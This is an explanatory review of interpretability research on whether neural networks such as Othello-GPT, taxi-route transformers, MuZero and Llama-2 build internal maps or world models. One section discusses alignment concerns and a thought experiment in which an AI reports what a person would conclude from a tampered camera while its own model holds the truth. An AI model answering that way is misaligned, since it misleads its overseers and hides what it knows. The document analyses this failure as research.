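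Switching off the pattern units in the middle layers lowered the probability of the matching move by only about 1.5 percent on average, so each had little influence alone. Lin and colleagues call their work an interim report and say they can't rule out that the network also contains one short algorithm. They add that the network has 25 million parameters, perhaps far more than the game needs, which leaves room for rules that wouldn't fit in a smaller one.

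Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. For each unit, they fitted a decision tree, a short chain of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict how active the unit would be. In the sixth layer, trees explained at least 70 percent of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 units. The network still predicted legal moves well when the researchers replaced such units with the outputs of their trees, while removing the units did much more damage.

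In a finer test of whether the rules were specific, the researchers switched off the units that detect one pattern and compared positions where that pattern made a move legal with positions where another pattern did. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34 percent of the first group and 8 percent of the second. The units clearly do what the rules describe, but in most cases something else kept the move's probability above that level. More than half the units in that layer didn't fit a short rule, and Singh and colleagues point to earlier work that found circuits that track flipped discs without using such rules.

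A bag of rules may not be an alternative to a map. One reader who commented on Lin and colleagues' post said that any program for checking legal moves, run in parallel, would look like a mass of unrelated local checks. Another said that replaying a game in order takes up to 60 steps while the network has only eight layers, so it has to compute the board some other way. The rules that Lin and colleagues found in the early layers produce the same board that Li, Hopkins and colleagues edited to change the network's moves, so this network seems to use the rules to compute its map. Support for the patchwork view would have to come from cases where the rules never add up to a consistent map, and Othello-GPT, with its near-perfect compression score, is a poor example.

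### A second look at Manhattan

The random-walk taxi network was a better example until Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined its internals. Their September 2026 preprint, *World Modeling in Transformers*, reports a highly accurate street map inside the same network whose directions had produced the impossible streets.

For 99.6 percent of intersections, the researchers could read the taxi's position from the network's activations at least 90 percent of the time. They could also read where a legal turn would lead, with 89 percent accuracy for intersections left out of the probes' training data. To check that the network used the represented position, they took a taxi one move from its destination and changed its represented position to another corner, also one move from the destination but in a different direction. In 93 percent of 200 cases, the network then chose the correct turn for the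 new corner. It never chose that turn without the edit, and it did so 8 percent of the time when they added a random intersection instead.

Beckmann and colleagues trace the bad directions to the network misidentifying its location. The network packs its representations of more than 4,500 intersections into a small part of its activations, so they overlap. Usually the signal for the current intersection is strong enough to stand out. When it weakens, the representation of another intersection can dominate, and the network outputs a turn that would be legal there.

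This happens mostly on rides unlike those in training. Vafa and colleagues drew the map from pairs of places typically 32 moves apart, while training rides typically began nine moves from their destination. About 57 percent of the rides that left the street network did so after at least 60 moves, with at least 20 still to go. Such situations made up 5.4 percent of the test and 0.1 percent of ordinary rides. Misplacing the taxi produces the kind of non-random error that the noise control didn't cover.

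The preprint also questions what compression measures. In all 146 pairs of routes to the same corner, the correct corner could be identified from the network's activations after both routes, even in the 94 pairs that failed the compression test. When the researchers moved the destination further away without changing the routes, the compression score dropped from 0.98 to 0.17. The score therefore partly reflects how hard the rest of the ride is, and a low score doesn't prove that the network mistook one place for two.

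The explanation is incomplete, though. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position after every move, compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69 and success on a severe detour test rose from 63 to 72 percent. If localisation were the whole problem, this should have improved the results more, unless the boost was too crude.

They confirm that the network groups places by their legal moves. For 91 percent of intersections, the representation was closer to the average for intersections with the same exits than to the average for any other group. But the network still represented each intersection separately, so it had a detailed map as well as the grouping. The grouping can also help the network recover from errors, because if it mistakes one intersection for another with the same exits, its next turn is still legal. In a smaller network that they followed through training, the grouping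 appeared before the separate representations of individual intersections.

Two other studies are less directly relevant to the Manhattan result. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) adapted compression and distinction to a network's internals by measuring how much two inputs' sets of active units overlap. They report that transformers that write out intermediate steps recover the states of the puzzles they solve. *TransitLM* (2026) introduces nearly 13 million public-transport route plans from four Chinese cities and reports that a model trained on them plans almost as well when a query gives only GPS coordinates. This is good evidence that the model doesn't depend on place names in the query, but it doesn't show how the model would handle a detour.

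The re-examination did little to change the earlier assessment of the networks trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read the taxi's position at only 13 percent of intersections in one network and 17 percent in the other, and could predict where a turn would lead in fewer than a quarter of cases. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier probe accuracy of over 0.9, because they count individual intersections and the earlier figures were averages over whole rides. Both networks did represent the direction of the destination, and changing that representation changed where the taxi went. They seem to have learned this direction and a set of familiar turns, but little of the street map.

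Those probes could have missed a map built from units other than intersections. Such a map would not so easily explain the detour results, because the detour test measures only the directions a network gives. A network with any coherent model of the streets should still be able to give valid directions after one wrong turn.

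## The view that the model is coherent but built from terms people do not use

A network can appear to have no model when it has a complete one built from unfamiliar terms. This nearly happened with Othello-GPT. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained linear probes that could hardly detect the representation of the board that its moves depended on.

### "Mine" and "theirs"

The probes were trained with the wrong labels. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* reports that linear probes reached at most 75 percent accuracy with the labels "black" and "white", but up to 99.6 percent with "mine" and "theirs", where "mine" is the colour of the player whose turn it is.

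Storing discs as "mine" or "theirs" suits the rules of Othello. If every disc changes colour and the turn passes to the other player, the legal moves stay the same, so one set of rules in these terms covers both players. A network that stored black and white would need separate rules for each player, or would have to combine colour with turn every time. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, points out that "mine" and "theirs" are the more natural terms for a network that plays both sides.

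A little algebra shows why the first linear probes failed. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The relative label is then

m = t · c

and the colour is c = t · m. A linear probe adds up activations with fixed weights, but it can't multiply one by another. If the network represents m and t separately, no fixed weights will recover c, because the same m means black on one turn and white on the next. A nonlinear probe can do the multiplication, and Nanda suspects that the successful probes in the original study did just that. He found that a linear probe trained only on one player's turns could read the colours almost perfectly. It also worked reasonably well on the other player's turns once he reversed its output.

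The new labels also made the network easier to control. To change a disc from "theirs" to "mine", the researchers only had to add a fixed vector to the activations at each layer. Measured against the altered board, the network's errors fell from an average of 2.72 to 0.10, about the same as with the original step-by-step edit. The network seems to have no second copy of the board, at least none that a linear probe can read. When Singh and colleagues erased the directions their probe used and trained a new one, its accuracy fell from 99.4 percent to 33 percent, no better than guessing among the three labels.

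This code is hardly alien, since people who play Othello also think about their own discs and their opponent's. The example mostly shows how easily researchers can mistake their own terms for the only sensible ones. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg illustrate this with an imaginary network that calculates gravity, in which one unit stores the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a distorted representation of distance or a direct representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law. Similarly, a network that tracks a planet might use the force on it or the shape of its orbit.

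Othello-GPT also represents which discs the latest move flipped, which a person looking at the board has little reason to store. Linear probes read this accurately, and subtracting it from the activations changed the network's predictions in roughly the expected way. The errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49, but the edit was much less precise than changing the board itself.

Even with the right labels, linear probes produce only a list of 192 directions in the activations, one for each combination of 64 squares and three labels. Nothing in the list connects "B4 is mine" with "B4 is theirs", or B4 with the square next to it. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for such connections. Their probe learns one vector for each square and one for each label, and it represents the whole board as

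B = Σ rₛ ⊗ fₛ

where rₛ is the vector for square s, fₛ is the vector for whatever label that square has, and ⊗ turns two vectors into a table of all the products of their entries. To test whether a square has a particular label, the probe multiplies B by the vectors for that square and that label and checks whether the result is high.

This probe read the board with 99 percent accuracy using just over half as many adjustable numbers as the separate linear probes. Compressing the linear probes to the same size by a standard method reduced their accuracy to 85 percent. The researchers built the probe with 64 squares and three labels, but gave it no information about which squares were neighbours. It still recovered much of the layout. For a typical square, about 60 percent of the most similar vectors belonged to squares that touch it.

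Part of this layout comes from patterns in Othello positions rather than from the network. The distances between squares in rows and columns explained 54 percent of the variation in how similar the squares' vectors were. When Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg replaced the network's activations with random codes for the same positions, the distances still explained 24 percent. They don't claim that Othello-GPT builds its board from these parts, and they note that the probe works only if researchers guess the structure in advance. Still, the result suggests a familiar layout underneath the relative labels.

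### Models that leave out the layout

Othello-GPT needs to track the board because the legality of a move depends on it. A *reinforcement learning* agent, which learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, may need to track much less. The *value* of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there if it follows a given policy, with later rewards usually counting for less. Some agents also learn a model of their environment to compare actions before choosing one. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such a model should be accurate about whatever affects these values and can omit the rest.

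Their definition uses a one-step look ahead called the Bellman operator. For a policy π and a function v that gives every state a number,

T_π v(s) = E[R(s, A) + γ v(S′)]

Here A is the action that π chooses in state s, R is the reward for it, S′ is the state it leads to, and γ is the discount on the future. E is the average over any randomness. The operator adds the immediate reward to the discounted number assigned to the next state. Applying it repeatedly gives the value of the policy.

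Suppose T uses the true environment and T̃ uses the agent's model. The model is *value equivalent* to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if

T_π v = T̃_π v for every π in Π and every v in V

The six-room building shows how a model can pass this test and still get the layout wrong. Suppose the only reward is in room F, and the agent always takes the shortest route there. From B, it moves east into C, which is one move from F. A model might wrongly predict that moving east from B leads to E, which is on the far side of a solid wall. E is also one move from F, so the model still gives B the correct value and is value equivalent for this policy and this reward. The error shows up if the agent must also judge its distance from room D, which is three moves from C but only one from E.

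Grimm and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Adding policies or functions can only reduce the number of models that pass, and a model that passes for all of them must be the true one. They also give a bound on how quickly the freedom disappears. With |S| states, |A| actions and known rewards, the set of transition tables that pass has at most

|S| · (|S| · |A| − j · k)

dimensions, where j counts the independent policies and k the independent functions. In a building with six rooms and four possible moves, an unrestricted table has 120 dimensions. Four policies and three functions leave at most 72, and four policies and six functions leave only the true table. An agent with one goal can therefore be very wrong about a building without losing anything, but an agent with many goals has much less room for error. *Proper Value Equivalence*, a 2021 follow-up, drops the separate set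 of functions and asks only that the model give each policy its correct long-run value.

Leaving things out can help when a model has limited capacity. Grimm and colleagues trained some models to predict the next state and others to be value equivalent, using the same randomly collected experience. They used each model to find a policy, then tested that policy in the real environment. In a grid of four connected rooms and in a game about catching a falling object, the value-equivalent models produced better policies in every comparison. The difference was greatest when the models had the least capacity.

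### MuZero's learned model

The best-known agent of this kind is MuZero, which *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced. Its predecessor AlphaZero planned with the actual rules of the game, whereas MuZero plans with a model it has learned. That model has three parts:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

MuZero's first function, h, turns the observations so far into an internal state s⁰. The second, g, takes an internal state and a possible action a and predicts the reward r and the next internal state. The third, f, estimates which actions look promising (p) and how good the state is (v). MuZero plans by applying g repeatedly to different sequences of actions. Training compares the predicted rewards, values and action choices with better estimates of each, but never compares the internal state with a board or a picture.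 The internal state can therefore leave out anything that doesn't help with those three predictions.

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 80 agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing Breakout. They had each agent's model predict the total reward from a sequence of actions, then compared the prediction with the actual total. When the actions were ones the agent would usually take, predictions a few steps ahead were very accurate. The errors grew with longer sequences, even though none was longer than those used in training. So the models weren't fully value equivalent even for the policy that had produced their own training data.

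The less likely an agent was to choose a sequence of actions, the less accurately its model predicted the result. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training were also inaccurate at evaluating the better policies that the same agent learned later, so more search with an early model would not have revealed how good those policies were.

He and colleagues then tested planning directly. MuZero normally concentrates its search on actions that its policy already favours. When the researchers removed this guidance and let the agents search freely, planning worked to some extent for the pole and failed completely in the other two tasks. For the pole, free search did much better with the real rules than with the learned model, so the learned model was at fault there. Besides saving time, the guidance evidently keeps the search among actions for which the model is fairly accurate.

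He and colleagues studied only one algorithm on three fairly simple tasks, and for the planning tests they replaced part of MuZero's usual method for estimating values. Even so, their results weaken the case for a coherent model built from unfamiliar terms, because a model that is accurate only for actions close to those the agent usually takes looks more like the patchwork described in the previous section. Value equivalence explains how a good model could omit the layout, but it doesn't guarantee that training will produce a good one.

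MuZero's internal states can be inconsistent in another way. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) compares the states an agent computes from real observations with those it predicts from the starting point and the same actions. In repeated experiments, the predicted states lay in a completely different region from the observed ones. One would expect the two to match, but training did not require it. The agent could therefore have two internal codes for one situation, depending on whether it had observed or predicted it, and a probe trained on observed states might not work on predicted ones.

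Researchers can train a model so that its internal states are closer to something people recognise. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) trained agents to reconstruct their observations and to make their imagined states agree with observed ones. This made it possible to decode the states into pictures of the game. The pictures were better for Go and Gomoku than for Atari games, and they became less accurate over longer simulations, although planning corrected many of the errors. Because these agents were trained to reconstruct the board, the results don't show whether ordinary MuZero represents one.

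### The argument for alien ontologies

Some researchers expect the difference between human and machine concepts to become far greater than it is in these games. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, wrote in a 2022 list of dangers that AI is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He also wrote that AI systems don't build their thoughts from human concepts, and that what happens inside GPT-3 would probably not translate into anything people could understand.

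In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), AI alignment researcher John Wentworth traced most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky to whether *natural abstraction* holds, meaning that most human concepts have a faithful and fairly short translation into the terms a powerful AI uses internally. Wentworth expects that it does. He thinks Yudkowsky rejects this, and he gives Yudkowsky a 10 to 20 percent chance of being right.

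Wentworth then considers what would follow if people built AI systems far more capable than themselves and those systems had foreign ontologies. In the extreme case, no faithful translation of a human concept would fit inside the system. More realistically, a translation would exist but be very long, so people would have to specify it very precisely. A system might then follow its own version of "keep people safe", which could differ from ours in unfamiliar situations. Tools for reading its internals would find only loose correlations. These problems would get worse as systems became more capable, because their ontologies would become more foreign.

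Yudkowsky's reply to the essay was milder. He would not be surprised to find recognisable thoughts about electrons in an AI, because he expects some overlap with human concepts wherever the task is purely to predict the natural world. He expects less overlap for concepts about what one can do with things, and least for concepts that depend on how the thinker works, such as "easy to understand". He also guessed that more of his disagreement with Wentworth was about whether current training methods can reliably give an AI an intended goal, even if a short translation exists. Wentworth answered that he doesn't expect those methods to do so either.

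Spatial concepts fall on both sides of Yudkowsky's division. The position of a staircase is a fact about the physical world, and a machine that predicts well should represent it somehow. But "a way up" is a concept about action, and a staircase is a way up for a person but not for a robot on wheels. A commenter on the essay made a similar point, that an AI would have different senses and means of acting from ours. The examples above fit this division fairly well. Othello-GPT's squares are in familiar places, but its labels depend on whose turn it is, and MuZero's training is entirely about actions and their rewards.

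A thought experiment from AI alignment, known as *world-model mismatch*, describes the practical difficulty. A person thinks of a room as a set of rigid objects. An AI might instead represent small parts that move continuously and sometimes hold together. To answer "How many boxes are on the shelf?", it would need a translation

c: S′ → S

from the states S′ in its own model to the states S in the person's. We would like it to work out what is happening in its own terms, apply c, and then answer.

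The AI could also get the right answer in ordinary cases by predicting what a camera would show and reporting what a person would conclude from the picture. If someone has tampered with the camera, this method repeats the person's mistake, even though the AI's own model contains the truth. Training on questions that people can check may not distinguish this method from translating the AI's model into terms people use, and this method may be easier to learn. Translation can also lose information. If the AI tracks bacteria and the person's model doesn't include them, the person will see only illnesses that come and go at random.

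### Which steps have evidence

Networks sometimes use terms that researchers didn't expect, as the Othello experiments show. They can also perform well without representing everything about a space. Grimm and colleagues prove how much an agent can omit for a given set of policies and goals. The grouping of places by legal moves, described in the last section, is a milder case because the taxi network also represented the individual intersections.

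The evidence for long or impossible translations is much weaker. Translating "mine" and "theirs" into black and white takes a single multiplication. But the known examples will tend to be easy ones, because researchers can describe a foreign code only after they have translated it, and they couldn't tell a code that nobody can translate from no code at all.

Yudkowsky's claim that ontologies become more alien with capability is mainly about systems that don't yet exist. The limited evidence from existing models points slightly the other way. City coordinates were a little easier to read from the largest Llama-2 model than from the smallest. More capable models also tend to agree more with one another about which things are similar, though they don't necessarily agree more with people. These trends might not continue in much more capable models. The contrary view isn't well tested either.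 Wentworth's essay explains why he cares about natural abstraction and how confident he is in it, but it reports no experiment that measures how long the translations are.

World-model mismatch is a thought experiment, not a claim that people really think only in rigid objects. Its force depends on an assumption about which method is simpler to learn. It also comes with a partial reply, that an event people can't understand matters to them only if it has consequences they do understand. If the AI knows about those consequences, people can ask about them without first learning its concepts. That helps only if the AI answers from its own model rather than by predicting what people would believe.

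Nanda draws a more optimistic lesson from Othello-GPT. He compares studying networks to "alien neuroscience" and says this one seemed unintuitive until he began to think in terms of its own colour and its opponent's. A simple change along one direction could then do what had previously required a complicated search. A foreign code is not a lasting obstacle if it has a simple translation. Finding the translation took about two and a half days, and the work began with some units that seemed to respond to opposite colours on alternate moves. Othello has fixed rules and a known board to check against, so this is weak evidence of how long the same search would take in a network that models a house or a street.

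The reply also works only if the model still contains the information to be translated. Othello-GPT keeps the full board and only relabels it, so we can work out the colours from the labels and whose turn it is. But if an agent in the six-room building represents only how many moves it is from F, it represents C and E as the same state, and no translation of that state can recover which of the two rooms the agent is in.

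## Whether a map that can be decoded is a map the system uses

Researchers cannot decode a difference between rooms C and E that an agent never stored. But a network's activations can also contain an accurate layout that has little effect on its behaviour. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. They filled a grid of 16 or 25 positions with unrelated everyday words, took a random walk over it, and gave four open-weight language models the words in the order of the walk. After enough steps, the models' activations came to reflect the grid, with more similar activations for words that were closer together on it.

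The models could reliably continue the walk with a neighbouring word when it was part of their own reply. They struggled when the same walk came in the user's message and they had to answer a few symbols later, although their activations reflected the grid just as well. They also struggled with a puzzle in which several examples illustrated a rule, such as "answer with the word two rows down", and accuracy reached about 40 percent on the smaller grid. Some models scored above 75 percent when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the rule was not the main obstacle.

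Part of the trouble was that the words' activations reflected the grid less faithfully when the words reappeared in the puzzle's examples. The model seems not to have carried the map over from the walk to the new task. Commercial models that write out their reasoning had some success with the puzzle, but not reliably.

Lepori and colleagues call a representation *deployable* in a given context if it plays a causal role in the response, and *inert* if researchers can decode it but the model doesn't use it.

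### What it takes to use something as a map

When researchers write that a network has a map, they may mean only that a probe can read the layout from its activations. Showing this requires a probe that works on items it was not trained on and does better than simpler information would allow. They may instead mean that the layout affects what the network does, which requires an intervention to show. Or they may mean that the network uses the layout as a map, which requires more evidence than one quantity affecting one output.

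In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) sets out what philosophers usually require before they say a system represents a space. The relations between its internal states must mirror the relations between places, and the system must use this mirroring in a way that explains its success. The closer the match, the better the system should do. Place cells are the standard example. Cells for adjacent places tend to excite each other, and in several models of route planning, the brain runs this network "offline" to find the shortest way to a goal.

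The fact that a network's states mirror geography is weak evidence on its own that the network uses them as a map. Williams points out that the states might mirror geography only because they mirror something else with a similar structure, such as patterns in text, and those patterns, rather than the geography, may explain the network's behaviour.

Suppose researchers edit a system's activations to add a door between B and E in the six-room building. If the system uses a map, it should list a south exit from B and a north exit from E, and its route between the two rooms should shrink from three moves to one in both directions. If it only starts listing the south exit from B, it is using a fact about B. The Othello board edit described earlier comes close to this standard, since changing one disc changed which moves the network treated as legal, even on boards that no game could produce.

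### The geography in word associations

Nobody has shown anything comparable for the world map that Gurnee and Tegmark decoded from Llama-2. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested how much of that map a probe could recover without a language model. He used *static word vectors*, an older technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers summarising which other words tend to appear near it. "Sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". For names of several words, he averaged the vectors, which ignores word order. No network processes the name, so this method has no stage that could work out a map.

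The test otherwise used the same places, the same split into training and test items, and the same kind of linear probe as the original. Probes on the static vectors explained 50% to 59% of the variation in coordinates (an R² of 0.50 to 0.59). The published R² for Llama-2 is 0.88 to 0.91.

Barenholtz looked for the words that carry this signal. Names of places further east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while names of places further west are closer to words like "ucla" and "purdue". Names of southern places are closer to "dengue" and "madagascar". A probe can combine thousands of such associations into a rough world map, even though none of these words specifies a coordinate.

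Llama-2 is still well ahead, but mostly because it is better at sorting places into countries. Placing every location at its country's average position scores 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, so R² on this dataset depends very little on the layout within countries. When Barenholtz removed the within-country differences from Llama-2's predictions, by replacing each one with the average prediction for the correct country, the score rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude.

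Some of that weakness comes from the probe. A probe fitted to the whole world reduces its error most by placing countries correctly, so it may miss finer information. Barenholtz removed everything from Llama-2's activations that linearly identified the country, then fitted a new probe to the remainder. Its predictions correlated with true positions within countries at 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, compared with 0.35 and 0.23 for the original probe. When he also removed what static word vectors could predict beyond the country, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2's activations therefore contain some information about layout within countries, and those vectors account for only part of it.

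Averaged word vectors also can't distinguish two places with the same name. To see how much this mattered, Barenholtz used another set of static vectors, one for each Wikipedia article. These "entity vectors" contain the associations of a particular place rather than those of the words in its name. For the places that have an entity vector, the table compares these vectors with GloVe, a common set of word vectors, and with two language models. Pythia-2.8B is an older open model.

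| What the probe reads | R² (latitude / longitude) | Correlation within countries | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

The entity vectors match Pythia on R², as Barenholtz emphasises, but their median error is twice as large. R² depends heavily on the largest errors, so two probes can have the same R² while one is usually much closer.

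Barenholtz also withheld each of five continents in turn from the probe's training. The probes then did worse than guessing the average position, whichever representation they used. R² ranged from −0.94 to −0.22 for the word vectors and language models. For the entity vectors, it was −0.03 for latitude and −0.68 for longitude. With the Americas withheld, the Llama-2 probe typically missed their longitudes by about 150 degrees.

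When Gurnee and Tegmark withheld single countries, their probe still tended to place them in the right direction. That was some of the better evidence for a layout beyond regional labels, but the finding does not extend to withheld continents. The continent test is harsh, though, because a probe trained without the Americas has few examples of far-western longitudes. If Llama-2 has a coherent layout in unfamiliar coordinates, a linear conversion that works for Europe, Africa and Asia might also not work elsewhere. The continent result is what one would expect from regional associations, but it doesn't rule out a map.

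Barenholtz concludes that accurate decoding, even on places the probe was not trained on, can't by itself distinguish a map from word associations. He does not claim that language models lack world models. He points out that the entity vectors had an unfair advantage, because each place was already identified and the vectors were learned from Wikipedia, the source of the place names. Averaged word vectors, on the other hand, summarize how words relate only crudely, so they probably understate what associations can do. The largest language model he tested has only seven billion parameters, and much larger ones may do more than coarse sorting. His comparison also doesn't test whether a model uses the information the probe reads.

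### Floors and headroom

A probe score therefore means little without a baseline, and Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a general way to include one. The *floor* is how well one can predict a quantity from some simple information chosen in advance. The *ceiling* is how well one could predict it from everything the system received. The gap between them is the *headroom*, and the useful figure is how much of it the probe recovers:

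share of headroom = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A negative share means that the probe did worse than the simple information. The headroom can also disappear. If a robot always walks the same corridor at the same speed, the time alone gives its position, so the floor rises to the ceiling. If its camera fails, nothing it receives reveals its position, so the ceiling falls towards the floor. In either case, a probe score can't show whether the system tracks its position well.

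Garg saw the second effect in small networks trained to combine the results of simulated studies. When the data became noisier, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, while the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The share of headroom recovered was 78 percent before and 82 percent after, so the lower score was not evidence that the networks' representation had deteriorated. Similarly, if a probe's score falls when a robot enters an unfamiliar building, the reason may only be that the robot has less information there.

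Othello is a good test case because the moves completely determine the board, so the ceiling is 1. Garg's floor uses simple facts about each square that don't require working out which discs have flipped. A predictor given only the square and the move number gets 62 percent of squares right. When it is also given whether anyone has played on the square, which player did, and how long ago, it gets 80 percent right. With this information it identifies the empty squares and gets the colour right on 64 percent of the occupied ones.

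Four fifths of the board can thus be predicted without computing any flips. The linear black-and-white probes in the original Othello study did no better than that. Garg's own version reached 74 percent accuracy, recovering −30 percent of the headroom between that floor and perfect accuracy. A nonlinear probe reached 89 percent, recovering 45 percent of the headroom. With the "mine" and "theirs" labels, the floor is 81 percent and a linear probe reaches 99 percent, recovering 92 percent of the headroom, so the network clearly represents the results of flips.

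This doesn't settle how the network computes those results. Garg notes that simple rules approximating flips would raise the floor. Lin and colleagues found a bag of such rules in the same network, and a high share of headroom is compatible with the network using them.

Garg also calculated floors for the Llama-2 geography probes, using only two- to four-letter fragments of each place's name. For places worldwide, spelling alone gives an R² of 0.61, and Llama-2 closes 70 to 77 percent of the gap between that floor and a perfect score of 1, depending on model size. For New York City, spelling gives 0.33, with a margin of error from 0.29 to 0.37. The largest Llama-2 model scored 0.36 and the smallest 0.22, so those scores provide no evidence of a city map. Place names in the city often include a borough or a number, which may be enough to explain the probe's scores.

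Garg thinks the claim of a worldwide map holds up, while Barenholtz thinks word associations may explain much of it. They disagree less than it seems because they use different baselines. Spelling is the right baseline for testing whether Llama-2 encodes anything about a place beyond its name, and it plainly does. Entity vectors are the better baseline for testing whether that information goes beyond word associations. Against them, Llama-2-7B achieves only about half the possible improvement, if we also take 1 as the maximum score. Neither calculation tests whether the model uses the map.

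### Adding and removing passages in a maze

The work of Ivanitskiy and colleagues left open whether their maze networks used the map, since researchers could read the maze from the networks' activations but had not managed to change the path by editing that representation. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, did change the path this way in two similar networks, nicknamed Stan and Terry. Stan solved 96.6 percent of its mazes and Terry 94.3 percent. The prompts again had a semicolon after each connection.

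Some parts of each network's first layer copy the two cells of a connection to the semicolon that follows it, so the researchers looked for the map in the activations just after this layer. They trained a *sparse autoencoder* on those activations. This second network splits the activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and then rebuilds the activations from them. Replacing the originals with the rebuilt ones didn't change the networks' behaviour, so the features together seem to contain what the networks needed.

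Terry had one feature for each connection in the maze. Stan used two at a time, one specific to the connection and a general one that appeared at semicolons. Spies and colleagues suspect that earlier edits based on linear probes failed because a change along the probe's direction would also have disturbed the general feature.

The researchers added a connection by setting its feature, at every semicolon, to the highest value they had seen it take, and removed one by setting its feature to zero. They tested 200 examples per connection and checked whether the network's path fit the altered maze. In one case, Terry rerouted through a connection that was in its edited activations but not in the maze it was given.

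Additions worked more often than removals. Stan was the extreme case, with 35 percent of additions succeeding and every removal failing. Testing a removal required a maze with an extra connection to take away, which made the prompt longer than any in training. Stan had learned a separate code for each position in the text and could not handle prompts of that length, so it would have failed even without the removal.

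The broader asymmetry is harder to explain. Spies and colleagues suggest that the networks rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. That fits the prompts, which list open passages but not walls. Removal may also be a less complete edit. Setting a feature to zero deletes the connection from one set of activations, but the original text still names both cells, and later layers might recover the connection from there. An added connection doesn't contradict anything in the text. The reported experiments don't separate these explanations.

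Adding a connection through Stan's activations sometimes worked, even though Stan failed when the prompt listed the same number of connections. It could therefore plan routes through some mazes that it could not process as text. At least part of its trouble with longer prompts was in processing the text, but someone who saw those failures might have concluded that its model of mazes stopped working for larger mazes.

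Each of these edits changed one relation between two places, and the route changed to match. That is better evidence that the networks use the representation as a map than changing a position would be. But the researchers changed only one connection at a time and tested only the task the networks were trained for, and Stan followed only about a third of the additions.

Tests on large language models have been cruder. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, describes finding three directions in the models' activations that correspond to the three dimensions of space. When the researchers pushed the activations along one of them, such as "right", and asked where an object was, the answers tended to follow the push, though less so for "in front of". The paper concludes that the models use this spatial representation. But pushing activations towards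 "right" just before the answer might only make the word "right" more likely.

### When Othello-GPT breaks the rules

The studies so far concern where things are. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) looked for the rules governing moves in Othello-GPT by testing whether its activations show that a move was illegal. A move can be illegal because the square is occupied, because it traps none of the opponent's discs, or because it would be legal only for the other player.

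Othello-GPT's top-ranked move is almost never illegal, but a small chance of error on each move adds up over a game. When Cao and colleagues had it generate 1,000 games, choosing each move at random according to its own probabilities, 885 contained only legal moves. To study violations under controlled conditions, they took legal games and replaced one move in each with an illegal one.

A linear probe trained on labelled examples classified the move just entered as legal or illegal with 89 percent accuracy. It identified the type of violation with 78 percent accuracy across four classes, and was least accurate on moves to occupied squares.

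They also built a detector that needs no labelled violations. It measures how far the activations travel from one move to the next,

dₜ = ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖

where zₜ stands for the activations at move t. The detector compares this distance with its usual value at the same point in legal games. An illegal move tends to be followed by shorter steps than usual, so the detector looks for a drop between the four steps before the move and the four that start with it.

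Given one illegal and one legal move picked at random, the detector scores the illegal one higher about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It did best on moves that trapped nothing (76 percent) and worst on moves to occupied squares (60 percent). When the steps were measured in the features of a sparse autoencoder instead, the best of eight designs reached about 75 percent overall. At the threshold that best balanced missed violations against false alarms, the original detector caught 66 percent of violations but also flagged 37 percent of the legal moves used for comparison.

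This result is modest and of little use for predicting violations. The detector needs the illegal move and the three moves after it, and the supervised probe reads the activations after the move has been entered.

The study shows that the decoded board changes according to the rules. Cao and colleagues compared 1,000 moves that flipped exactly one disc with other legal moves from the same positions that left that disc alone. The probe's reading of the disc changed sides only after the moves that flipped it. However, they leave causal claims to future work. They have not tested whether pushing the activations in the "illegal" direction would make the network break a rule, so nobody knows whether the network uses this information about legality.

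### Looking without a human template

Most of these studies started with something the researchers already had a name for, such as longitude, a disc's colour or a passage between two cells. They therefore have the bias towards human-looking models described earlier, and so do interventions when researchers use a probe to choose what to change.

Sparse autoencoders are the main attempt to avoid finding only what researchers look for, because they learn their features without labels. In the maze study, though, Spies and colleagues selected the relevant features using known connections. They trained decision trees to predict these connections from the features and kept the features that the trees relied on. This method misses any feature that doesn't match a connection on the researchers' list.

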